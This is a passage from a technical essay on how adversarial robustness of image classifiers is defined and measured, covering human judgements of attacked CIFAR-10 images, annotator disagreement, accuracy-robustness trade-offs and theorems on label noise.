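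Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label or one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, about 284, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, for example because a horse now looked like a different animal. The rest showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

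Under the error-region definition with people as the oracle, the network was right about the 284 images that now show something else, and the roughly 443 unclear images have no label. Counting the 284 as correct and leaving out the unclear images gives an accuracy of about 80%. That figure covers only the images this attack produced, and it assumes that the 7,371 images on which the network kept its answer still show what they did before.

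People's answers change much more often at larger perturbation budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study by Sharif and colleagues in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and note that some researchers have trained networks to withstand changes of 32/255.

### Whether 90% is a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible, and they reach the figure of 90% by a second route. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of images, it has the form

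loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where the last term remains however large N and D become. With perfect artificial images, the fitted formula levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to the human result. Reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current chips. Their best network used over 10^21, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion.

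I don't think the human result sets a ceiling on robust accuracy as benchmarks compute it. It limits classifiers that agree with people about altered images. A classifier that ignores the changes people respond to can score higher. The certified MNIST network did so, with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 87% at a budget where a researcher could change people's answers on 88% of the edited digits. Robust accuracy must fall below 100% only if two images with different labels can be altered within the budget into the same image, and two different photographs are almost never that close at 8/255.

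The human estimate of 90% is also uncertain. The labellers saw only attacks aimed at one network, and an attack aimed at people might have changed more of their answers and lowered the estimate. The panel was small, with only three members, all from the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and have published some of the images as an online quiz so that others can add their labels.

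The study shows that the gap between 73.71% and 100% overstates the number of mistakes. A network that labelled altered images exactly as these people did would score about 90%, so roughly ten of the missing 26 points are little evidence of whether the network recognises images less well than people do.

### Text and chat models

Text has no counterpart to the small pixel change, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Henderson and colleagues note that researchers try to preserve meaning by allowing only certain edits, such as replacing words with synonyms, but that these rules don't guarantee the meaning stays the same. In a survey by Jia and Liang, people sometimes changed their answers after the edits. One attack on a translation system counted as a success when the German output contained the words for "dog" and "sit", but the attack had put those words into the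 English sentence, so the translation was correct. Henderson and colleagues propose to do without the oracle. They divide the change in the output by the change in the input and compare this ratio with its usual value for pairs of ordinary texts. On a summarisation task, the average ratio was 135 under attack and 2.2 for ordinary pairs. But the method needs a model to measure changes in meaning, and for one film review the model measured no change after the attack had added two words. For chat models, there is often no single correct reply, and evaluators usually ask a person or a second model whether a reply counts as a failure. The second model can differ a good deal from people, as GPT-4 did on the altered photographs, and an attacker can try to fool it too, since it is also a classifier.

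## Inputs on which people disagree

The definitions so far assign every relevant input a single true label. This assumption was already doubtful for some of the altered digits in the previous section, because the labellers agreed on neither the old digit nor a new one. Unaltered photographs can have the same problem. If one careful person sees a cat and another sees a dog, c(x) has no obvious value, and whoever builds the oracle must choose a rule for combining people's answers into one label.

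### A majority of two votes

Suppose 50 people label a blurry photograph x, and 26 choose "cat" and 24 choose "dog". A majority oracle gives c(x) = cat, and the classifier also outputs "cat". An attacker then changes a few pixels to produce x', and two people switch from "cat" to "dog". Now 26 people choose "dog", so c(x') = dog.

| Prediction on x' | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
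|---|---|---|---|
| still "cat" | not adversarial | not adversarial | adversarial |
| now "dog" | adversarial | adversarial | not adversarial |

Because two people changed their minds, the classifier is wrong under at least one definition whether it keeps or changes its answer. If it keeps its answer, it is wrong under the error-region definition, although 24 of 50 people agree with it. If it changes its answer, it is wrong under the other two definitions, although 26 people agree with it.

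The majority can also change without an attacker. If 52% of all potential annotators would answer "cat", a new panel of 50 has a majority for "dog" about one time in three, and a tie about one time in nine. A panel would need about 1,700 people to return "cat" 95% of the time. With smaller panels, nobody can tell whether the altered pixels or the choice of annotators reversed the vote.

### How much people disagree about CIFAR-10

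Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how common such images are. They asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each participant saw 200 images, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten labels arranged around the image in shuffled positions. The researchers asked for speed and accuracy but set no time limit. An obvious image appeared after every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded 14 of the 2,571 participants for failing too many checks. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. The researchers paid $1.50 per participant, just under $4,000 in total.

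Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide. On sharp photographs of clearly different objects, people make so few errors that 50 answers per image provide little information. Even in CIFAR-10, about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Xiao Zhang and David Evans turned these answers into a score for each image. Write η_y(x) for the share of annotators who give x the label y, and let c(x) be the label recorded in CIFAR-10. The label uncertainty is

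u(x) = 1 − η_c(x)(x) + max { η_y(x) : y ≠ c(x) }.

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the recorded label, 1 if another label is as popular as the recorded one, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. The photograph with 26 votes for "cat" scores 0.96 if the recorded label is "cat" and 1.04 if it is "dog".

If all the dissenters choose the same label, the score is twice their share. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, which then means fewer than one dissenter in twenty. About 2% score above 0.7, or more than one in three. (The paper also says that some 400 images score above 1.2, which cannot be right if only about 200 score above 0.7.)

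### Four ways to repair the oracle

**Dropping disputed images.** Let m(x) be the share of annotators who choose the most popular label for x. The evaluator can set a threshold τ, say 60%, and test only on images that reach it:

R(b) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ≠ c(x'), given that m(x) ≥ τ].

The result describes only the easier images. The original difficulty also remains, because the attacker can start from an image that is clearly a cat and end at one with a 24–26 split, where two votes again determine the true label.

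In an experiment by Zhang and Evans, this changed little on CIFAR-10. They tested a network that Carmon and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and removed the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty scores. Ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. By these figures, the 200 removed images account for about 170 of the network's 4,050 robust-accuracy failures, or 4%. Zhang and Evans describe the experiment as letting the classifier abstain, but their scores depend on the annotators' answers and the recorded label, which are not available for a new image.

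**Letting the oracle abstain.** The threshold can apply to the altered image instead:

R(b) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has m(x') ≥ τ and h(x') ≠ c(x')].

With a threshold of 60%, ten of the 50 annotators must switch before the true label can change from "cat" to "dog". The classifier's answer doesn't count on images where neither label reaches the threshold, so it can call a photograph that might show a cat or a dog a truck without penalty.

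Abstention also makes learning slower. Diochnos and colleagues point to models in learning theory in which a teacher may answer "I do not know". Take again the rule that outputs 1 when certain bits of a 100-bit string are all on. A learner could identify those bits with 100 questions by switching off one bit at a time. If the teacher abstains whenever flipping one bit would change the true label, it answers "I do not know" to all 100 questions. The learner can instead switch off two bits at a time, because the teacher answers 0 exactly when the rule depends on both. This identifies any rule that depends on two or more bits, but it may take 4,950 questions.

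**Accepting a set of labels.** The oracle can return every label that at least a share τ of annotators choose, S(x') = {y : η_y(x') ≥ τ}, and count a mistake only outside that set:

R(b) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ∉ S(x')].

At a threshold of 20%, both "cat" and "dog" are acceptable labels for the disputed photograph, but "truck" is not. But a classifier can then switch between "cat" and "dog" every time a pixel changes invisibly and still have zero risk on such images.

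The concentration theorem still applies, because its proof works for any set of undesired inputs. If the accepted labels always include the majority label, the undesired inputs form a smaller region than before, so the bound is weaker. For standard normal inputs, if accepting several labels cuts the counted error from 1% to 0.1%, the perturbation budget at which adversarial risk must reach one half rises from 2.33 to 3.09.

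**Using the shares themselves.** The simplest version charges the classifier for the share of people who disagree with it, 1 − η_h(x')(x'). But an attacker can then raise the charge against any classifier to one half by blurring a cat until people are evenly split. Subtracting the charge for the best possible answer removes this effect:

R(b) = E[max over x' within distance b of x of (max_y η_y(x') − η_h(x')(x'))].

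In the example, the penalty for answering "cat" on the altered image is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. The table gives the penalties for three answers on that image, in which nobody saw a truck.

| Oracle | "cat" | "dog" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstains below 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts labels with at least 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the shares | 0.04 | 0 | 0.52 |

The last row seems the most sensible, but it needs about 50 annotators for every altered image. Repeating the CIFAR-10H study on one attacked copy of the test set would be affordable, but the formula requires finding the worst image within the perturbation budget, which means labelling many candidates for each original.

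### Training on the annotators' answers

People's answers to unaltered images are much cheaper to collect, and a network can learn from them directly. Instead of the single label "cat", the training target is the share of people who chose each label, called a soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a majority vote discards information about how people differ and makes models falsely confident on ambiguous inputs. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) treats the recorded label as a single random draw from the shares, so the 26–24 photograph would be labeled "dog" 48% of the time.

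Peterson and colleagues tested whether soft labels help against attacks. They took eight networks trained on the 50,000 ordinary training images and trained them further on CIFAR-10H images, once with the recorded labels and once with the share of annotators who chose each class. They then attacked both versions with the fast gradient sign method at an ℓ∞ limit of 4 levels out of 255, and scored the predictions against the recorded labels.

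| Network | Accuracy under attack, recorded labels | Accuracy under attack, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 7% | 8% |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% |
| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% |
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 17% | 29% |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% |

Five networks improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the gradient step many times and returns the image to the permitted range after each step. It reduced accuracy to 0% with recorded labels and 1% with soft labels.

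The claim of robustness in the paper's title is therefore based mostly on the loss, which was about half as large after the gradient sign attack and rose more slowly under the repeated attack. A lower loss means the networks were less confident in their wrong answers. This helps if a person reviews uncertain cases, but an attacker who only needs a wrong answer still succeeds on 99 images out of 100.

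Soft labels do improve accuracy without an attack. In a separate experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10H and raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a larger benefit on a set of hard and ambiguous images, where soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points beyond any gain from correcting the majority label.

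### Budgets that shrink near the boundary

The repairs above change the true label but not the attacker's budget b. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) change the budget instead in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that no single distance suits every input, because classes are close together in some places and far apart in others.

Their simplest example has two inputs closer together than the budget, one labeled 0 and the other 1. A classifier that labels both correctly has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, since the attacker can always reach the other input. A constant classifier is wrong on half the data but has a risk of only one half, so it is better by this measure.

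A budget can also be too small. Suppose the data are four points in the plane, and the true label depends on whether a point's height is above 1.

| Position | Lower point | Upper point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.9 | 2 | 1.1 |

A horizontal boundary at height 1 withstands any change of less than 0.1, and the gap on the left is too narrow for a larger budget shared by all points. But on the right, the boundary passes needlessly close to the lower point. A boundary that rises to 1.45 there would leave a distance of 0.55 on both sides, yet a test with a fixed budget of 0.1 would rate both boundaries the same.

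Chowdhury and Urner therefore let the budget of each input reach as far as the Bayes-optimal classifier keeps its answer. Write r(x) for the distance from x to the nearest point that the Bayes-optimal classifier labels differently. Where the data distribution leaves that classifier's answer open, they give each point the label of the nearer class. The adaptive risk is then

Pr[h(x) ≠ y, or h(x') ≠ h(x) for some x' closer to x than r(x)],

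where y is the recorded label of x. A perfect classifier has zero adaptive risk, however close the classes are. In the example of the cat, the altered image lies beyond r(x), because the majority has changed, and so the attack doesn't count.

Disagreement makes a fixed budget especially harmful. Chowdhury and Urner describe inputs spread evenly over two separate rectangles of height 2, where the two labels are nearly equally likely everywhere. Suppose that 52% of people answer "cat" in the upper half of each rectangle and 48% in the lower half, and that each recorded label is one person's answer. The Bayes-optimal classifier then depends only on an input's height. Against an attacker with budget b, it has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.48 + 0.52b. A classifier that gives one label to each rectangle has a risk of 0.5. Once b exceeds about 0.04, this second classifier has the lower risk, and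 it disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one on half of all inputs. The paper's proof puts the threshold at half that value, which is too low. Under the adaptive risk, the Bayes-optimal classifier is again the best.

The definition is very strict, however, because the budget extends to the true boundary. The earlier linear classifier, tilted by one degree, has an ordinary error of 0.56%, but its adaptive risk is 50.3% because its boundary is closer than the true one for half of all inputs. The risk falls to zero only when the tilt is zero. If the budget is half the distance to the true boundary, the risk is 1.1%, about twice the ordinary error.

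Nobody knows r(x) for photographs. Chowdhury and Urner replace it with ρ, the distance from x to the nearest differently labelled example in the dataset, and give x a budget of c·ρ, where c is a constant (not the labelling function). With c at most 1/2, the permitted regions of two differently labelled examples never overlap. For the four points above, this gives budgets of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

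For a disputed photograph, this estimate can be badly wrong. Two different photographs almost never lie within a few grey levels of each other, so the nearest one labelled "dog" may be very far from the photograph voted "cat" by 26 to 24. That photograph would then get a large budget, although changing a few pixels is enough to reverse the vote. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, given enough data, adding examples from the permitted regions does not harm nearest-neighbour classification, but their proof assumes that every input has one certain label.

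### Concentration restricted to disputed images

The unrestricted estimates of concentration on CIFAR-10 allowed robust accuracies above 90%, far higher than any network achieves. Those estimates rely on a classifier that errs only on the set of images that expands least under perturbation, such as the darkest photographs. Zhang and Evans object that no learning method would produce such a classifier.

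They illustrate this with inputs from two normally distributed clusters, where an input's true label is that of the nearer cluster. The least expanding set is a half-space at the outer edge of one cluster, as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The inputs there and their neighbours all have the same label, so even a method that copies the label of nearby examples would classify them correctly. Real errors occur mostly near the boundary, where they are easier to reach.

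Zhang and Evans use human disagreement to identify the inputs where errors are likely. For each of many networks, they averaged the uncertainty scores of the test images it misclassified. For the robust networks on RobustBench, this average was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 over all test images. The average for misclassified images also rose as networks became more accurate in training, which suggests that they learn the clear images first.

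They then added a condition to the concentration problem. Among all sets E that satisfy

Pr[E] ≥ e and average of u(x) over E ≥ γ,

find the one whose expansion E_b has the smallest probability. With γ = 0, this is the original problem. For larger γ the smallest expansion can only grow, because fewer sets qualify.

As in the unrestricted problem, the smallest expansion equals the lowest error-region risk a classifier can have, but here the classifier must have an ordinary error of at least e, and its errors must have an average uncertainty of at least γ.

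To estimate the value, Zhang and Evans split the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images in half. On the first half, they used the earlier search that adds one ball (or cube, for ℓ∞) at a time, and required each new ball or cube to have an average uncertainty of at least γ = 0.17. They measured the final set and its expansion on the other half. The table gives the resulting limits on robust accuracy for a required error of 5%.

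| Budget | Limit ignoring labels (γ = 0) | Limit with γ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the two limits differ by only 1.4 percentage points, and the second varied by about one point between repeated runs. The difference is larger for an ordinary error of 8%, the error of the best robust network at the time. The limit falls from about 90% to about 82%, while that network achieved 66%. Zhang and Evans conclude that uncertain inputs may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does. By their figures, the network's 34% risk consists of 8 points of ordinary error, 2 added by concentration, 8 added by the uncertainty condition, and 16 that neither explains.

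### Does disagreement explain the errors?

Zhang and Evans call 82% the most robustness one can hope for at that error rate, but apart from sampling error, their search can only establish that the limit is 82% or higher. The search finds a set that meets the conditions, and the best such set may expand less. In the unrestricted problem, searching with half-spaces had already found much better sets than searching with boxes.

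There is also reason to think a better set exists. If a change of 8/255 alters few people's answers, most neighbours of a disputed image are also disputed, so the set of all disputed images should expand slowly. A search with balls and cubes would probably miss this set, because disputed images need not lie close together in pixel space. A classifier that erred only on disputed images could be quite robust.

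The limit also applies only to classifiers whose errors resemble those of existing networks, because Zhang and Evans took the value of 0.17 from those networks. Since scores are never negative, an average of 0.17 to 0.23 means that at most 23% of a network's errors can have a score of 1 or more. For the other 77% or more, the recorded label was the most popular one among the annotators, so the average doesn't show that most errors are on disputed images.

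Disagreement among annotators is an imperfect measure of ambiguity. One careless click among 51 gives an otherwise unanimous image a score of 0.04, a sizeable fraction of the average, which is below 0.1. The participants were working quickly on tiny images, and some might have agreed if they had looked longer. Most importantly, they saw only unaltered photographs, so their answers show where people disagree about x. The error-region risk depends on the label of x', and an attack may turn a clear photograph into a disputed one.

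People and networks may also find different images difficult. Since few datasets have 50 labels per image, Zhang and Evans tried to replace the annotators with confident learning, a method that uses a network's predicted probabilities to find doubtful labels. On CIFAR-10, the images it flagged corresponded only weakly to those on which people disagreed.

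## Random and wrongly recorded labels

A dataset attaches one recorded label y to each input, and evaluators treat y as the true label c(x). Sometimes the input does not determine the label. Two patients can have identical test results although only one of them is ill, so no function of the test results is right about both. In other cases the input has a definite label but somebody recorded a different one, such as "dog" for a clear photograph of a cat. Random labels have led to a dispute over whether accuracy and robustness conflict. Wrong labels cause real errors when a network learns them, and they make a benchmark's scores inaccurate.

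Learning theorists model wrong labels as the output of a faulty oracle. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys the standard models for two labels. Under random classification noise, the oracle flips every label independently with the same probability η. Under Massart noise, the probability can vary by input but stays below a bound smaller than one half. Under malicious classification noise, an adversary picks the label in a share η of the draws. Diochnos uses "risk" only for disagreement with the true labels and calls disagreement with a faulty oracle the disagreement rate. A test error is therefore a disagreement rate unless every test label is correct.

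### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) wanted to explain why networks trained to withstand adversarial changes lose accuracy on unaltered images, as they and others had observed. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.2% of the unaltered test images correctly. A network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 classified only 79.6% correctly, but its accuracy under attack was 41.9%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network.

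Their model draws the label first, y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability, and then generates the input from it.

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d further features equals μy plus standard normal noise, where μ is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2μ = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, and the average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The first feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

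**Theorem.** Any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p) against an ℓ∞ budget of 2μ or more.

When p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The proof compares two error rates.

1. Let u be the classifier's error rate on inputs whose first feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on inputs whose first feature disagrees. The ordinary error is pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ.
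2. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have under the opposite label. If the first feature agreed with y, the attacked input looks like an ordinary input with label −y whose first feature disagrees with its label. The classifier errs on those with probability v, which here means that it answers y.
3. If the first feature disagreed with y, the attacked input looks like an ordinary input with label −y whose first feature agrees. The classifier answers y with probability u.
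4. The accuracy under this attack is therefore pv + (1 − p)u. Since p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error.

A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches the bound and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. No classifier has higher robust accuracy in this model, however much data it is trained on.

### The attack changes the most probable label too

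The second and third steps work because nobody could tell the attacked input from an ordinary input of the other class. For the same reason, the attack changes the label that the Bayes-optimal classifier would give. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of y = +1 given the input are

x₁ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + 2μ · (sum of the weak features).

With the numbers above, the first term is ±2.9. The second is normally distributed with mean 18y and standard deviation 6, and the attack moves its mean to −18y. For a typical input whose first feature agrees with its label, the odds are over a billion to one in favour of y before the attack and 3.5 million to one against y after it. The attack can reverse the Bayes-optimal label of 99.4% of inputs.

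The table compares three classifiers at a budget of 0.06. In the last column, c is the Bayes-optimal label and the attacker can change only the weak features.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, judged by y | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | 0.6% | 0 |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% | 99.4% |

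Under the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier that performs best without an attacker is one of the worst with one. Under the error-region definition, the Bayes-optimal classifier is best with or without an attacker, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The classifier that reads only the first feature fails almost everywhere under this second definition, because it keeps its answer when the most probable label changes.

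The averaging classifier in the first row is highly accurate but not robust. It disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier only where the weak features nearly cancel out and the first feature determines the Bayes-optimal label. Such inputs are rare, but an attacker can reach them from almost any input. The tilted linear classifier had the same problem.

### Replies to the trade-off

Suggala and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the definition and prove that it disappears under their stricter definition. If the Bayes-optimal classifier supplies the true label, every classifier that minimises the ordinary error plus any multiple of the strict risk is Bayes-optimal. This is because the Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error and a strict risk of zero. Since the strict risk is never negative, every minimiser must also have the lowest ordinary error.

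They also recovered the result for the usual definition under a margin condition: almost no input may lie within the perturbation budget of a point with a different Bayes-optimal label. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, 99.4% of inputs lie that close to such a point. If the reference classifier isn't Bayes-optimal, the trade-off returns even under the strict definition, because the classifier with the lowest ordinary error then disagrees with the reference on some inputs.

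*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) treats the same conflict as a paradox. Under the usual robust loss, a model that gives the true probability of each label for every input is not optimally robust. The paper proposes a "self-consistent" robust error, which the true probabilities do minimise. This requires the loss at an altered input x' to compare the model with the label probabilities at x', so the proposal follows the error-region definition. It also has the same practical difficulty as that definition, because a dataset has no labels for x'.

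In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) accept the definition and question the data instead. They object that no classifier can robustly separate the classes in this example, whereas people seem to do so for photographs. They cite *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) for the finding that real image classes are well separated in the input space, in which case a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

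Separation between the images of a dataset is weaker evidence that the classes are separated than it seems, because samples in high dimensions are far apart whether or not the classes are. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the example above, practically no two with different labels are closer than 4 in the ℓ∞ distance, more than sixty times the budget. A rule that copies the label of the nearest sample would therefore resist every attack on these samples, but by the theorem, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs from the same distribution.

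### Reasons to keep the original result

In the example, y is set before the input is generated, so an attacker who changes the input does not change y. Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. One feature, the record of past defaults, is hard to alter, while thousands of details of spending and wording each give a faint hint. An applicant who adjusts these details does not become more likely to repay. The lender wants the answer for the original, unaltered application. Diochnos and colleagues describe this as the aim of the corrupted-instance definition, and the theorem states what must be given up to achieve it.

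Much of the theory uses this version. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) defines robust error using the label drawn with the original input. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) penalises a classifier whenever an attacker can move a point into the opposite class, and calls the minimiser the adversarial Bayes classifier. In the example, the adversarial Bayes classifier uses only the first feature, while the Bayes-optimal classifier uses all of them.

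Tsipras and colleagues suggest another reason, involving the choice of oracle. Models sometimes score higher than people on image benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. Suppose people see only the first feature. Their label for an attacked input then stays the same, although the most probable label under the data distribution has changed. With people as the oracle, the Bayes-optimal classifier is wrong on the attacked input even under the error-region definition. So the error-region definition removes the conflict only if the data distribution supplies the true label. A classifier that agrees with people everywhere is less accurate on the recorded labels than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

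It is uncertain how much of the loss on CIFAR-10 this explains. Bartoldson and colleagues later trained a network for the same budget on far more images, and it reached an ordinary accuracy of 93.7%, above the 92.2% of the ordinary network here. The two networks also differ in size, but the later result shows that the data did not limit accuracy to 79.6%.

When labels are random, no classifier can have a corrupted-instance risk below the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, whatever the perturbation budget. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) attributes a limit on provable robustness to this error.

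### Learning wrong labels

Large networks can fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It does not always occur, even for ordinary error. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, observed it for a network on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

Overfitting that doesn't raise the ordinary error can greatly raise the error under attack. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all have the true label 0. An annotator labels 10,000 of them and gets 100 wrong. The classifier returns 1 at exactly those 100 points and 0 everywhere else. Its ordinary error is zero, since a new input has probability zero of being one of those points. But an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move about 86% of inputs onto one of them. With 10 wrong labels, the attacker can do this for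 about 18% of inputs.

This example also contradicts a remark by Suggala and colleagues that ordinary training is enough for robustness when the Bayes-optimal rule is unique up to sets of probability zero. The classifier with 100 bad points has the lowest possible ordinary error, but its strict adversarial risk is 86%.

Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version, assuming that a limited number of small balls together hold a large share of the data, that each ball holds a reasonable part of it, and that each contains only one class. Given enough training examples with random classification noise, every ball contains a mislabelled example, and any classifier that fits the training set is vulnerable at every point in the balls.

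In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) removed the assumptions about the balls. For any bounded region that holds a share q of the data, N is the number of balls of radius b/2 needed to cover it.

**Theorem.** Suppose the noise rate is η and the number m of training examples satisfies

m ≥ (8N / (qη)) · ln(2N/δ).

Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has adversarial risk at least q/4 at budget b.

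The proof for two labels runs as follows.

1. One of the two true classes holds at least half of the region's probability, so at least q/2. With high probability, at least qm/4 training examples belong to this class and lie in the region.
2. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of this class's probability in the region. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold at most half of it.
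3. Each remaining ball misses all the mislabelled examples of this class with probability at most (1 − η/(2N)) to the power qm/4. The condition on m makes this at most δ/(2N), so with high probability no remaining ball is missed.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most b apart. Every input of this class in a remaining ball is therefore within the budget of a mislabelled training example, which the classifier gets wrong. These inputs have a probability of at least half of q/2.

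Paleka and Sanyal state the theorem for the corrupted-instance risk, but their proof extends to other definitions. The mislabelled example that the attacker reaches has the same true label as the starting input, so it is also an error under the error-region definition. Under the prediction-change and strict definitions, the bound drops by at most the ordinary error. Unlike in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, changing the definition does not remove the problem. The theorem also requires no knowledge of unseen labels, because each adversarial example is a training input with a wrongly recorded label.

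### The role of dimension

The number of balls N usually grows exponentially with the dimension. Covering all possible MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 takes about 10^548 cubes of side 0.2, five along each of 784 axes. Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher estimate of 10^784. With N this large, the theorem requires more training images than anyone could collect.

No stronger theorem holds without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, where the true label is 1 if the first coordinate exceeds one half. They allow 1.01^n training examples in n dimensions, about 19 trillion for n = 3,072, with any share of wrong labels below 1. A classifier that follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled examples fits all of them, and its adversarial risk at any perturbation budget below 1/4 tends to zero as n grows. Random points on a high-dimensional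 sphere are so far apart that hardly any new input lies near one of the examples.

This does not contradict the earlier theorem on concentration, which shows that an error region with positive probability must come close to nearly every point of the sphere. The mislabelled examples are a finite set with probability zero, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Real data may have dense regions that a few balls can cover. In an example from the paper, a share r of the inputs falls inside one small cube whose side equals the budget, and the rest are spread over the whole space. One ball covers the small cube, so a number of examples proportional to 1/η guarantees a risk of r/4. The theorem lets an analyst choose the region that gives the best result, but nobody knows an efficient way to find that region in general.

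### Experiments with wrong labels

Wrong labels harm networks at far smaller sample sizes than the theorem requires. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped a share of the labels. They trained a four-layer network until it fitted all the labels, when it could, and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255.

With little pixel noise, the images of each digit were so nearly identical that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and its test error and error under attack stayed low. With a noise variance of 1, the network fitted the flipped labels, and for a range of flip rates its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack jumped. On the full MNIST set with randomly reassigned labels, the error under attack again rose much faster than the test error.

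In the experiment with two digits, most successful adversarial examples lay close, in the network's internal representation, to mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as expected from the theorem. The network learned the correct labels first and the flipped ones much later, so stopping training early left it less vulnerable.

Adversarial training makes a network somewhat less likely to fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, whereas an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted about 8,000 of the random labels.

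The same resistance may account for part of the lost accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues set out to explain, without any true label having to change. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual cat resembles a labelling mistake, because nothing near it has the same label. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also failed to learn such rare images and then misclassified similar ones in the test set. As the ℓ2 training budget rose from 0 to 0.25 and then 1, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks fell from 99.98% to 97.23% and then 86.03% on the training images, and from 95.25% to 92.77% and then 81.62% on the test images.

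### Why networks do worse than the theorem predicts

Paleka and Sanyal checked whether a low hidden dimension in the data could reconcile the theorem with these results. In earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, the error under attack reached 80% both with 70% noise and a budget of 0.001 and with 10% noise and a budget of 0.004. If N grows like (1/b)^k, these figures imply a dimension k of about 1.4, which is not credible for photographs.

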